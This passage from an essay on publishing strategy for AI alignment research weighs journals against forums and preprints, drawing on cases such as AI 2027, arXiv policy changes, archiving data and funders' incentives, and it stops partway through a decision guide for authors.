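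They even cite conceptual work that organisations published on their own websites. One example is a study by Forethought, a research nonprofit, on whether AI systems that do AI research could cause a very rapid increase in AI capabilities. Its co-author Tom Davidson and another Forethought researcher, Rose Hadshar, were in the safety report's writing group, so the other writers had little need to search an academic database for it.

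Bengio and colleagues could also risk using unreviewed papers because they had their own reviewers. Outside specialists read early drafts. A panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society then commented on the full text. An official working alone can't arrange this kind of review, and may have more reason to rely on a journal's peer review.

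### How AI 2027 reached officials

Some arguments about AI have reached senior politicians without a journal or an evidence review. In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published a website, *AI 2027*, with a detailed scenario in which companies build superhuman AI within a few years. The next month, US Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo, that he had read the scenario.

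Public letters can be even shorter. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in a major speech that September. The statement contained no argument for a referee to assess, and its influence came from its signatories, who included leading AI scientists and the heads of the largest AI companies.

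*AI 2027* also benefited from Kokotajlo's reputation, press coverage, a vivid story and good timing, since AI was already a major political subject. We can't tell how much each of these contributed. Many other posts and letters about AI have had no visible effect on anyone in government, so these two successes don't mean that skipping peer review is a good strategy. Neither case shows that a politician changed a policy as a result.

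The forecast behind *AI 2027* also had problems that a referee might have caught. In June 2025 a critic writing as titotal published a long analysis of the model that Kokotajlo and colleagues had used to predict when AI would reach certain abilities. Much of it concerned the assumption that the length of tasks AI can complete might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months, so AI would be able to complete tasks of any length within five years. This is a strong assumption, and titotal argued that it lacked a good justification.

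Forum readers disagreed about whether the AI 2027 timeline forecast should have gone through peer review. One pointed out that most of its audience had neither the time nor the expertise to check the model, and would see many pages of supplementary analysis and assume the authors knew what they were doing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was less sympathetic in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*: "You want peer review? Earn it with views."

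The critic had been content to ignore the forecast until a YouTube video about it got millions of views. The problem is that this kind of review comes only after an argument is popular. In this case, the critique appeared about a month after Vance had read the forecast.

The critique did lead to improvements. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland paid titotal $500, agreed to fix several mistakes and maintained that superhuman AI programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility. They first said that the criticisms wouldn't move their median forecast much, but later edited their reply to accept that the resulting changes might move it significantly. Lifland then released an updated model. Public criticism can therefore improve a model, but it depends on a very careful reader. *The practical value of flawed models* had examined the simulation code and rejected the faster-than-exponential assumption,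 but had missed several of the problems that titotal found.

A journal would have been a poor solution, because at the usual pace of publication the scenario might have appeared after the events it described. Kokotajlo and colleagues could instead have paid a few specialists to spend several weeks examining the model, then published their reports with the scenario. Officials would then have had an independent assessment from the start.

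### What officials might infer from silence

Jakub Growiec, the economist whose paper on extinction risk was rejected by eight journals, wants journals to publish such work for a different reason. If economics journals contain almost nothing about advanced AI and its dangers, officials may conclude that economists don't expect advanced AI or don't think it is dangerous. Growiec says this is clearly not the consensus among economists.

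A lack of journal papers about a risk is weaker evidence that few economists are worried if editors reject most papers on the subject. Suppose an official starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that many economists see a serious risk. The official thinks the chance of finding a substantial journal literature is 80% if they do and 10% if they don't. Finding no such literature should lower the official's estimate from 50% to 18%. But if editors reject so many papers that even widespread concern would produce a substantial literature only 20% of the time, finding none should lower the estimate only to 47%. An official who doesn't know about the rejections will therefore be far too confident that few economists are worried.

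Growiec's argument is reasonable, though there is no evidence about how often officials think this way. It also gives editors more reason to be open to the subject than it gives any one author to spend a year on a submission. Growiec mentions a paper on existential risk by Chad Jones of Stanford in a leading economics journal. Philosophy journals have published much more on the subject, including the *Philosophical Studies* special issue, so one more philosophy article would do little to change an official's impression of the field.

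### Who gets asked for advice

Governments also get advice directly from researchers, and British civil servants seem to value this highly. In Talbot and Talbot's survey, half of the respondents found academic work through people they already knew, 30% had approached academics they didn't know, and about two thirds wanted academics to act as informal advisers. Respondents valued general expertise at least as much as specific research, which suggests that a reputation built over many papers matters more than any single paper.

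Experts can take part in the International AI Safety Report without an academic post, though having one probably helps with the more senior roles. Of the report's 24 senior advisers, 17 were at universities. But the writing group included people from nonprofits such as Epoch AI and Apollo Research, and one of the two lead writers, Stephen Clare, was independent. Lifland was one of the informal reviewers, despite the dispute over *AI 2027*.

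Journal publication could influence policy in several ways, and the best supported is that officials ask the author for advice, but the evidence for this is indirect. Doberstein's results suggest that officials trust academics, and philosophers generally need journal articles to get academic jobs. That could justify a young philosopher publishing regularly over several years, but it is a weak reason to send a journal one urgent argument about AI, especially if the author already works at a university or knows the officials who need to hear it.

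## Keeping arguments findable and citable

An alignment argument written in 2026 may matter most several years later, when developers build the kind of system it describes. Readers will then need to find it and check exactly what the author claimed. A lasting record is one of the main benefits of publishing in a journal. Journals are good at keeping papers available, though less reliable than many authors assume, and a preprint can have much of the same protection.

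### How a DOI works

An ordinary web link breaks when the page moves. A DOI goes through a lookup service, so if an article moves, its publisher can update the address and old citations will still lead to it. But a DOI doesn't store the article. Eve (2024) explains in *Digital Scholarly Journals Are Poorly Preserved* that if the publisher closes, somebody else must have a copy and point the DOI to it.

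Dark archives keep copies of articles out of public view and open them only when the original source fails. One, CLOCKSS, stores publishers' articles at 12 academic institutions around the world. In an older system called LOCKSS, libraries hold their own copies, compare them automatically and repair damaged ones from another library's copy.

Archives rarely have to open a journal. *Open is not forever* (Laakso, Matthias and Jahn, 2020) reports that the archive CLOCKSS covered 26,000 titles and had opened 64, while Portico covered 33,803 and had opened 138.

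### How much disappears

Eve checked 7.4 million works with DOIs against the catalogues of eight archives. About 58% were in at least one archive and 28% seemed to be in none. Eve excluded the rest, mostly because they were too recent, weren't journal articles or lacked a usable date.

The 28% probably overstates the risk to a typical article. Eve sampled up to 1,000 works from each publisher, so a publisher with 1,000 articles counted as much as one with a million. Suppose one publisher archives 95% of its million articles, and a hundred small publishers each archive 60% of their 1,000. Sampling this way would give an estimate of about 60% archived, when the true figure is 92%. Eve also couldn't count printed copies in libraries or authors' copies in university repositories.

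Large publishers did much better than small ones. Six of the seven largest had at least half of their work in two or more archives. So an article in a big academic publisher's journal is probably quite safe.

Most unarchived articles are still online, so Eve's figure measures risk rather than loss. Laakso and colleagues found 174 open-access journals that had vanished from the web between 2000 and 2019. They counted a journal as vanished if less than half of its volumes were still openly available. The main directory of open-access journals listed about 14,000 titles in 2019, so the known losses are fairly small. However, the count would miss any journal that left no trace in an index.

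According to NordMedia Network's *Open Access, but How Long?*, more than half of the vanished journals were in the social sciences and humanities. Only about four in ten journals in the directory reported any archiving arrangement. An author considering a small open-access philosophy journal, or a new venue such as the Alignment Journal, should ask the editors which archive holds the journal's articles.

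Ordinary web pages disappear much more often. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* sampled nearly a million pages that a web archive had collected between 2013 and 2023 and checked whether they still existed in October 2023.

| What researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Web pages from 2013 | 38% gone by 2023 |
| Web pages from 2021 | about 20% gone by 2023 |
| All sampled web pages, 2013 to 2023 | 25% gone by 2023 |
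| Works with DOIs | 28% in none of the eight archives |
| Open-access journals | 174 vanished between 2000 and 2019 |

The first three rows cover the whole web, including shops and abandoned personal pages, so posts on a busy forum probably disappear less often than the pages in those rows. But most of the missing pages came from websites that were still running. Missing pages on working sites made up 16% of the sample, and pages on dead sites made up 9%. Even if a forum runs for decades, a post can disappear because its author deletes it.

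### What protects a forum post

A forum post remains available as long as its host, another site or the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves snapshots of web pages, keeps a copy. If three copies each have an independent 10% chance of disappearing, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. But the same team runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so a post on both is less protected than a post on two independently run sites.

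The Internet Archive is a useful but incomplete backup. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (Macgregor and Davidson, 2026) cites a 2007 study that recovered only about 53% of a set of online references from the early 2000s through the archive's Wayback Machine. The service has improved since then. But Google doesn't show the archived copies, as Brian Tomasik points out in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, so a reader who remembers an argument but not the page's old address may never find it.

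Arbital, a site for explaining difficult subjects, hosted a large collection of alignment articles by Yudkowsky and others. The project ended in 2017, and the site became slow and unreliable. In early 2025 the LessWrong team moved its public pages to LessWrong. The articles survived because a team with the money and skills to move them thought they were worth saving. A less famous author's personal blog might not be saved. Any paper that cites an Arbital page by its old address also relies on somebody maintaining the redirect.

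### The price of a fixed version

A page's text can also change while the page stays online. Macgregor and Davidson cite research in which more than 75% of references to web pages led to content that had changed since the author cited it. Many of those changes may have been trivial, but even a small edit matters if a critic has quoted the original sentence. When Kokotajlo and Lifland edited their reply to titotal's critique of *AI 2027*, for example, they changed how much they conceded. Anyone discussing the dispute needs to know which version they are reading.

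A journal article doesn't change after publication, which helps critics but can frustrate its author. Tomasik updates essays whenever a new idea or fact comes up, and can't do that with a published article. An author who changes their mind can publish a second paper, but people may keep citing the first. Tomasik isn't very worried about this, and thinks a record of how a writer's views developed may be useful to others.

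For alignment arguments, the inability to make small updates is a bigger drawback. A forum author can replace an outdated example about a language model in five minutes, but in a journal article the example stays permanently and makes the whole argument look older than it is.

Many journals also charge readers. Tomasik says that making an article free to read often costs several thousand dollars. Posting a preprint solves most of this problem at no cost, if the journal allows it and readers know it exists. The preprint may differ from the published version, so the author should upload the final accepted text if the publisher permits it.

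### What a preprint already provides

A preprint on arXiv is in some ways a better record than either a post or an article. arXiv gives the paper a permanent identifier and keeps every version under it, so the author can correct a mistake in the second version and a critic can still cite the first.

arXiv's prospects look good too. In February 2026 it arranged for Portico and Germany's national library of science and technology to keep dark copies of its papers. It became an independent nonprofit in July. Physics Today reports that it has raised enough money for its expected needs over the next three years, and that the Simons Foundation has promised support for at least five.

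Smaller servers can be much less reliable, even when a university runs them. Macgregor and Davidson found that more than a fifth of European repositories, most of them run by university libraries, were dead at their listed addresses. About 12,000 scholarly works cited or used material at those addresses. Some repositories had reopened elsewhere without redirecting the old links, so their papers still existed but the cited links no longer worked.

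Journals have a clearer advantage in getting work cited. Tomasik notes that academics normally cite formal publications and professors may want academic readings for their courses. The citation advantage is smaller in AI, where even the International AI Safety Report cites hundreds of preprints.

Wikipedia's sourcing policy is stricter. It largely rules out forum posts and other self-published work, unless the author is an established expert whose work in the field has already been printed by independent publishers. A journal article can usually qualify as a source, but an unknown author's post is unlikely to. Editors still may not cite the article, and Tomasik advises authors not to add their own papers. A DOI would also help Wikipedia's readers, since 11% of the reference links that Pew Research Center checked there were dead.

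Journal publication usually also puts a paper in scholarly databases, where evidence reviewers can find it. But Laakso and colleagues warn that two of the main databases, Scopus and Web of Science, cover some languages, regions and disciplines better than others. An author who wants this benefit should check that the databases include the journal before submitting.

### Stricter rules at arXiv

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited every author to two new papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the limit as a stopgap while staff improve their moderation tools. It reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, nearly double the number two years earlier, and that these generated almost 9,000 support requests. The limit will rarely affect a philosopher who takes months over each paper.

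The rules on content matter more. In *Policies for specific content types*, arXiv says it typically doesn't accept opinion pieces, proposals for future research or "very short work". Many forum posts fit one of those descriptions.

Forum users have disagreed about how strictly moderators treat alignment work. In one discussion, a commenter said the moderators plainly didn't want forum posts. Another replied that the rejected papers were mostly hastily converted posts, and pointed to alignment papers that had been accepted despite imperfect formatting. A third had rewritten and expanded two forum pieces into proper preprints and thought the effort clearly worthwhile. On this evidence, an author should expect to rewrite a post before submitting it. Much of that work would also help with a journal submission.

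In late 2025 arXiv became stricter about review articles and position papers in computer science, the section where many alignment papers belong. A review article summarises existing research, and a position paper argues for an opinion. Authors must now show that a journal or conference has accepted such a paper after peer review, or moderators will probably reject it. 404 Media quotes arXiv as saying it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and that language models had made them easy to produce.

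The change is narrower than it sounds. The Decoder explains that arXiv had never officially accepted either type, though moderators used to make exceptions, and that ordinary research papers, including those on technology's effects on society, are unaffected. Other arXiv sections may adopt the same practice if they see a similar surge in submissions.

Thornley's theorems look like research, and an essay urging companies to stop training a certain kind of system looks like a position paper, but many alignment arguments contain some of each. An author can make rejection less likely by stating a specific new result and explaining how it differs from earlier work, though the moderators will decide how to classify the paper.

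According to Library Learning Space (2026), first-time submitters have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field since 21 January. Before that, an email address from a reputable research institution was enough. Academics who haven't used arXiv before, including many philosophers, will therefore notice the change most.

In May 2026, 404 Media reported that arXiv would ban authors for a year if a submission contained clear proof that they hadn't checked a language model's output, such as invented references. After the ban, arXiv will consider their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

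### SocArXiv and the alternatives

In November 2025, SocArXiv paused AI papers, except for work that a peer-reviewed journal had already accepted. The policy that replaced the pause, *AI Policy* (2026), no longer excludes AI as a subject, but it bars superficial theoretical papers that make big claims for a "proposed framework". Exceptions are possible for peer-reviewed work or on appeal.

Some of the warning signs that SocArXiv gives its moderators could also describe an honest alignment post. They include claims that nobody can test, assumptions without evidence, and text broken into many short sections with bullet points. An author can easily fix the formatting, but an argument about systems that don't exist yet is often hard to test.

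SocArXiv stopped taking arts and humanities papers, including philosophy, in September 2025, according to its *Moderation Policy* (2025). It still accepts law papers, so people writing for law reviews can use it. It doesn't allow pseudonyms, so forum authors who use them would have to post under their real names.

Under these rules, a server that treats an argument as a position paper or a speculative framework may post it only after a journal has accepted it. The author then loses the preprint's main advantage, which is reaching readers early, so it makes more sense for most authors to try another server first.

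PhilArchive is the obvious choice for a philosophical argument. Its broad collection of AI papers suggests that it screens submissions lightly. Zenodo, run by the European physics laboratory CERN, takes research from any field and gives each upload a DOI. Some universities also have their own repositories. Stanford authors affected by arXiv's rule, for example, can deposit their papers in the Stanford Digital Repository and get a DOI immediately.

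Any of these servers could tighten its rules, as arXiv and SocArXiv have done, so authors should check a server's current policy before relying on it. A forum author who wants a lasting record can upload a fixed copy to Zenodo or PhilArchive, link to it from the post, and save the post itself in the Internet Archive. This takes an afternoon and keeps the argument findable and citable even if every journal rejects it.

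## Why organizations and funders disagree

People have argued since at least 2008 about whether alignment researchers should publish in journals. Around then, a college friend of Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, said that people would take the Singularity Institute more seriously if it published in academic channels. The institute's supporters replied that academic publishing is slow and better suited to people who want tenure than to people who want to figure something out.

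The two sides still disagree, mainly about when much stronger AI will arrive, whom researchers need to convince, whether there is an academic literature on their topic, and who pays for the extra work.

### The Singularity Institute's changes of mind

By March 2011 the institute was about ten years old and had published nothing in an established peer-reviewed journal. Luke Muehlhauser, whom it had accepted as a visiting fellow, had read about 80% of the literature on machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically. He thought the literature was still behind Yudkowsky's 2001 thinking on the most important issues, perhaps because the institute had never explained its ideas in the language and journals that academics used.

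In *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, Muehlhauser gave five reasons for publishing. Many donors knew the difference between a conference paper and a journal article, and would value the institute more if it published in journals. Its views would look less like a cult's. Staff would spend less time answering questions such as "Why not just program the AI to maximize human happiness?" if they could point to a short published reply. Able researchers who had never heard of Yudkowsky might start working on the problem. Publication would also invite criticism, some of it useful.

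He admitted that the work would be a slog. The institute had hired mathematicians and fundraisers but seemed to have nobody trained mainly in philosophy. He advised finding a co-author with a university post and a long publication record. Soares later wrote "Cheating Death in Damascus" with such a co-author, and the *Journal of Philosophy* accepted it.

A month later Muehlhauser made the opposite case in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011). He wrote that articles on websites, including Yudkowsky's essays and Nick Bostrom's preprints, seemed to have had more influence than the versions in journals. Journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise, and had to satisfy biased reviewers and editors who disliked novelty. It was easier to influence academics who already knew how to publish, as the institute's associate Carl Shulman was doing.

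Commenters found some gaps in this argument. Bostrom's preprints had presumably gone on to appear in journals, so their success was not a reason to avoid submitting. Website articles also take time to write, so journal publication adds only the work of making them fit for a journal. One reader had just seen a philosophy dissertation from Rutgers whose three named inspirations were John Stuart Mill, John Rawls and an essay Yudkowsky had posted online in 2001. Academics did sometimes find the institute's unpublished work, then, although that reader still favoured journals.

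In June 2012 Alyssa Vance argued on LessWrong that academic papers are a terrible way to discuss AI safety. Vance compared publishing ideas to releasing software, where a shorter cycle lets you fix mistakes and build on earlier work sooner. When the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky posted a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky answered at similar length in about three weeks, while a journal could easily have taken a year. Vance also couldn't remember ever being convinced of an informal philosophical argument by an academic paper.

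Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, replied that he no longer agreed with either of his 2011 posts. He accepted that papers were bad for discussion. In three hours of talking the day before, he, Yudkowsky and two other researchers had covered more than a 20-page paper could. But he thought papers were good for reaching particular people, because famous scientists receive several supposed unifications of physics every month and use peer review to decide what to read. He named two people who had come to the subject through Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste": Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later became a grantmaker, and Jason Matheny, who later ran the RAND Corporation, a large American policy research organisation.

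Two readers like that could be worth thousands of ordinary ones. But it isn't clear that journal publication attracted them, because Muehlhauser also said that far more people read such papers on their authors' websites than in the journals. Another reader in the discussion, who had become much more interested in the subject because of Bostrom's papers, attributed this partly to peer review but more to the papers being clear, rigorous and self-contained. This supports writing a proper paper more than it supports spending a year getting it accepted.

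Muehlhauser also said the institute would go elsewhere if a journal asked for 30 hours of revisions that didn't improve a paper. Vance knew of an academic paper that had taken hundreds of hours over a full year. Muehlhauser said the difference was that academics' careers depend on satisfying supervisors and particular journals, and his staff's careers didn't.

### Tomasik turns against journals

Tomasik at first favoured journals. In spring 2014 he wrote an article for one, partly to learn what the process involved. While reviewing earlier work for it, he found dozens of fascinating papers he would otherwise have missed, some by people with very different views from his.

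By 2015 he was inclined against academic publishing most of the time, because writing in the style journals require took a lot of effort and didn't necessarily bring much benefit to someone who didn't want tenure. He made an exception for people who could get funding as graduate students, since a university would then be paying them to do the work.

Tomasik gave a fuller explanation in *Why I Usually Don't Formally Publish My Writings*, in late 2016. He was about 30% of the way through the years he hoped to spend on these questions, and he wanted to cover as much ground as possible in the rest. He thought of his website as a public research notebook. Most of what he wrote wasn't original or thorough enough for a journal, and making it so would have meant studying far fewer questions. He also gave reasons he called irrational, such as disliking being told what to change.

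Tomasik thought the best reply was that one person doesn't have to study every question. Journal articles could help create an academic field, and other people would then take up the neglected questions. He called this a decent argument but thought it supported building a research community in general more than publishing in journals. Many of his topics also fell between disciplines. A paper on how cattle grazing affects insect suffering would be too empirical for most philosophy journals and too focused on ethics for most ecology journals.

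His reasons apply much better to some alignment researchers than to others. Someone who posts twenty exploratory notes a year is in a similar position to his. But Thornley had a few theorems to defend, and he could polish them for referees without giving up a whole programme of exploration.

### The Center for AI Safety pays philosophers to write papers

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 fellowship was a serious attempt to create the academic field that Tomasik had described. According to its drafts page, *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, the fellowship supported PhD students, postdocs and professors of philosophy. They were to clarify unclear concepts in AI safety research and publish the results to guide technical work and strategy. Guest speakers included well-known philosophers and safety researchers from DeepMind.

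Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, recommended a $1,433,000 grant for the fellowship. The grant also paid for a workshop on how well AI systems withstand deliberate attempts to fool them, and for prizes at a machine learning conference in 2022.

According to CAIS, the fellows wrote eighteen papers, created the special issue of *Philosophical Studies* and received $50,000 to run a workshop for technical and conceptual researchers. By late October 2023, the fellowship's news page listed four journal articles, nine drafts and four newspaper or magazine opinion pieces. Because journals take so long to publish, some of the articles were probably under way before the fellowship began.

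If the entire grant had gone to the fellowship, each paper would have cost about $80,000. The real figure is lower, because the grant also paid for the other projects and the fellows did more than write papers. Still, with $80,000 a funder could commission forty outside reviews of existing forum posts at $2,000 each, the most the Alignment Journal planned to pay a reviewer.

Alignment authors often can't find a journal whose editors consider their topic philosophical. The special issue also avoided this problem, since it called for papers on AI safety. CAIS listed the draft of *Shutdown-seeking AI* on 31 May 2023, and the journal accepted it seven months later.

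CAIS doesn't seem to have repeated the fellowship. In November 2026 its page still described only the 2023 cohort, and there seems to be no published evaluation. Some of the philosophers kept working on AI. Thornley went on to lead projects in decision theory, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein continued to publish on the subject. But they were already interested enough to apply, so we can't tell how much of this they would have done anyway. A useful evaluation would compare how many fellows and how many narrowly rejected applicants were still working on AI safety three years later.

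PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, reported in a review of its 2024 programme that it had more senior fellows than in 2023 and more research ready to publish. Six of eight mentors rated the outcomes at least 7 out of 10. However, the mentors were judging projects they had supervised, and their ratings don't measure whether publishing the results would help anyone.

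### Should funding depend on publication?

In 2023 David Krueger, a computer scientist then at Cambridge, suggested a much cheaper way to get researchers to publish, which was to make their funding depend on "legible outputs", meaning work that outsiders can read and judge. He had been urging people outside universities to submit their work to machine learning conferences, and recounted these conversations as a dialogue in a forum post. The researchers say that everyone they want to talk to already works with them. Krueger answers that strangers may have useful expertise, and that machine learning researchers are becoming more interested in safety. They concede this but say they are too busy and don't know how to write such papers. Krueger concludes that they have the wrong incentives.

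Krueger had machine learning in mind but said researchers should probably engage with other academic communities too, if their work could fit there. In a comment on Kulveit's *You should go to ML conferences* (2024), one researcher wrote that a huge proportion of a conference's value comes from meeting people and discussing research, and that they had only occasionally discovered a paper at one. Publishing in a philosophy journal, however, doesn't involve meeting people, so advice that makes sense for machine learning could be poor advice for philosophy.

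Krueger also offered the cynical explanation that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because anyone who wants to work in the area has to talk to them. One commenter pointed out that anyone can read a forum post by following a link. A second agreed that the explanation was wrong, and thought it much more likely that the extra work really isn't worth it, or that researchers exaggerate how much work it is because academic formatting and peer review are boring.

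The main objection came from a researcher working on neuroscience and AI safety, who said that the effort might be worthwhile for some people and not for others, and that it wasn't obvious that nearly everyone was making the same mistake. For some, the researcher said, getting results into a conference would halve how much research they finished, and the effect would be worse if it also influenced what they chose to study.

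Another commenter, who wrote for both forums and journals, answered that this was the wrong calculation. Publication is a public good because most of its benefits go to other people, so individuals who weigh only the benefits and drawbacks to themselves will publish too little.

The logic is sound, though incomplete. Suppose publishing takes a researcher *c* days of work, and the benefit is worth *b* days of work to the researcher and *B* to everyone else. The researcher will publish only if *b* is greater than *c*, but publication is worthwhile overall if *b* + *B* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 38, *b* is 15 and *B* is 40, the researcher won't publish, although the total benefit of 55 days exceeds the 38 days of work.

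But new research is also a public good. If other people lose *D* because the researcher has less time for new work, publication is worthwhile only if *b* + *B* exceeds *c* + *D*. With *D* at 30, the benefit of 55 is less than the total loss of 68. The public-good argument shows why researchers might publish too little, but funders can't conclude that they do without comparing the paper with the work it would replace.

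If a forum argument takes 20 working days and journal publication takes 38 more, as guessed earlier, a researcher who takes every argument through a journal spends 58 days on each and finishes about a third as many. Each journal argument would have to be nearly three times as valuable as one posted only on a forum to make up for this. That is plausible for a researcher's best argument but very unlikely for all of them.

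Incentives also depend on who employs the researcher. The neuroscience researcher observed that academics already get jobs, grants and status for visible signs of progress, which leads them to split results into too many papers and exaggerate their importance. A researcher living on an AI safety grant may have almost no reason to write for outsiders. Krueger's condition would make most sense for researchers on such grants, but it would make the academics' habits worse.

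Thousands of academics already depend on visible outputs for their funding, and one sceptic asked why they weren't enough. Someone replied that nobody was funding them to produce the right kind of output. That is a good reason to fund alignment research, but not a reason to make peer review a condition of the grants.

Journal acceptance would be an especially bad condition for a grant. Suppose a philosopher has a two-year grant and submits a finished paper on the first day. If each journal takes 4.2 months to decide, the philosopher has time for about five submissions. The chance that at least one journal accepts the paper is 68% if journals accept 20.5% of papers, and 41% if they accept 10%. The funder would penalise many people for bad luck and encourage everyone else to choose topics that referees already like. Requiring a clear preprint or a submission instead would avoid most of these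 problems.

Funders may still be tempted to judge a paper's quality by whether a journal accepted it. A forum commenter who had talked to several funders believed that most AI safety grants depend on superficial markers, because grantmakers rarely examine the technical details. If so, a referee's report would at least mean that a specialist had examined them, though a funder could also pay a specialist directly to do this.

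Another suggestion in the discussion was to pay someone to turn the best forum research into papers, since one person could learn the conventions and apply them many times. Muehlhauser, who considered something similar in 2011, thought volunteers could find and download the literature but doubted they could write parts of a paper, because few people can think and write like a mainstream philosopher. A language model could now do much of the conversion, though an author would have to avoid journals with rules like the ban at *Philosophy & Public Affairs*.

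### What organisations pay for now

Some organisations support philosophical work on AI without tying it to university philosophy departments. The Future Impact Group's page *AI Philosophy* lists projects led by people from universities, nonprofits and Google DeepMind. Thornley's projects are in decision theory, and Kasirzadeh, now at Carnegie Mellon University, works on the philosophical foundations of relations between humans and AI. Three other researchers are leading a project on training AI systems to help with decision theory, which could matter more than a few extra articles by people if it works.

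The Cosmos Institute pays for prototypes. Its *Announcing the Second Cohort of Cosmos Grants* describes 25 grantees, including award-winning philosophers, poets and champion debate coaches. Their projects include testing the moral intuitions of language models. A philosopher can show a prototype to engineers within months, but it is hard to see what prototype could replace Thornley's theorems, which apply to all agents that meet certain conditions.

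Other groups have mostly stopped relying on journals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the field built a "parallel universe" where young researchers can get training, find funding and publish their own work as quickly as companies release new models. Work that Forethought published on its own website reached the International AI Safety Report. The Alignment Journal's founders bet instead that researchers would accept peer review if it were faster and reviewers were paid.

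Funders who do want academics involved have to decide whether to support people or institutions. One commenter in the forum discussion *The role of academia in AI safety* suspected that a university would accept money for an AI safety professorship, spend it on whatever its professors were already doing, and mention AI safety in the press release. A grant for a particular professor's project is easier to judge. CAIS avoided much of this risk by choosing the philosophers itself and having them work only on AI safety.

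Another argument for paying university philosophers doesn't depend on the quality of their papers. A forum commenter estimated that more than half of the field's talent works at the leading AI companies, and worried that this influences the field's beliefs about how hard alignment is. The commenter would have liked established academic fields to think about AI independently, even though they would probably reason less well. The estimate is only a guess, and philosophers have ties to AI companies too. But a funder who shares the worry has a reason to support academics even if journals are slow.

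### How much time is left

Researchers who expect much stronger AI very soon have a reason to avoid journals. Jacob Hilton, who used to work at OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone expecting a takeoff within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing."

The delay before acceptance is probably the smaller part of the problem. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that much stronger AI will arrive within a certain period, that the risk is the same every year, and that a benefit is worthless if it comes after that AI. The table gives the chance that a benefit arrives in time.

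| Even chance of much stronger AI within | Benefit after 20 months | Benefit after 5 years | Benefit after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 56% | 18% | 3% |
| 5 years | 79% | 50% | 25% |
| 20 years | 94% | 84% | 71% |

Even someone with the two-year view should think a typical article is more likely than not to come out in time. But the article's main benefits may come much later. A young philosopher might need five years to get a permanent post, and their students might need five more to contribute anything. Someone with the 20-year view should value those contributions about 23 times as highly as someone with the two-year view does, even though their estimates of the article's chance of coming out in time differ by less than a factor of two.

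A funder can reasonably support a philosophy fellowship while a researcher with shorter timelines refuses to spend a week on referees' comments, because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. Good evidence about acceptance rates or review times wouldn't resolve their disagreement unless they first agreed about AI progress.

Some arguments will matter most once developers build the systems those arguments describe. The assumption that late benefits are worthless is too harsh for these arguments, but a preprint can preserve them too.

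### Whom researchers need to convince

The neuroscience researcher in the 2023 discussion had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work, but still got neuroscientists' attention. They wrote blog posts that assumed a neuroscientist's background knowledge, and before posting, they emailed the scientists whose work they discussed to ask for comments. They were confident that far more neuroscientists knew their ideas than if they had spent the same time on papers. Journal authors had sometimes said the researcher might be the first person, apart from close collaborators and referees, to read their article in detail.

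A supporter of journals replied that this researcher was unusually proactive and had a PhD, and that people early in their careers struggle to get a hearing without a publication record. Both may be right. Emailing works well when an author knows which experts matter and can get them to reply, but it can't reach the strangers with useful expertise whom Krueger had in mind, because the author doesn't know who they are.

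Another commenter had shown forum articles to people working in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a good reason for that. Others couldn't tell what the article meant, because it had too little connection to mathematics or code. A journal's acceptance might help with the first group, but the second needed a clearer article, which the author could have written without submitting it to a journal.

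### Whether there is a literature to join

The philosopher William MacAskill said in a 2018 interview that people outside universities can make much faster progress on questions academics neglect, such as which charity does the most good. He thought academics usually did the best work on the questions they do study, such as the foundations of ethics.

Philosophers have debated some alignment questions for decades, including those about rational preference and decision theory. They have written much less about others, such as how a particular training method affects a model's goals.

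An established literature doesn't guarantee a paper a fair hearing, though. In *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare*, Growiec describes coming to AI as an economics professor through the theory of economic growth, a large and respected field. Editors still rejected his paper on extinction risk seven times before any referee saw it.

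## How to decide for a particular paper

Researchers who disagree about humanities journals in general can still agree about a particular paper, because much of the decision depends on who should read it, what it is about and how much rewriting it needs. The steps below are in order, and the answer to an early one can make the rest unnecessary.

### 1. Name the reader

Before rewriting anything, the author should write one sentence saying who ought to change their mind and what that person would then do differently. "Engineers who train AI agents should stop using this kind of reward" is specific enough, but "People should take the problem seriously" is too vague.

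An argument meant for engineers should go straight to them, but a journal is a good place for an argument meant for philosophers who dispute its premises. Some authors are really writing for a hiring committee, and they should admit this to themselves because it affects which journals are worth trying and how long it makes sense to wait.

### 2. Look for a literature

A quick place to start is PhilArchive's category page *Artificial Intelligence Safety*. It lists unpublished manuscripts beside journal articles, and only the articles show that editors accept work on the question. In a forum discussion, Goldstein described a growing group of academic philosophers working on AI safety and linked to a collection of their papers on the website of the academic publisher Springer.

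The author should then try to write a paragraph naming the published claims that the argument would overturn or extend. If there aren't at least two or three articles to answer, editors will probably say the paper is out of scope, as they did with Growiec's. Philosophers have sometimes discussed the question under another name, so it is worth asking one before giving up.

The Journal of Philosophy doesn't publish papers that mainly comment on articles published elsewhere, so an author with a rebuttal of a forum post would have to turn it into a paper on a more general question. The journal does accept replies of up to 5,000 words to articles it has published in the past five years. A reply like that is much less work than a full paper, and its relevance is obvious.

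### 3. Post the argument first

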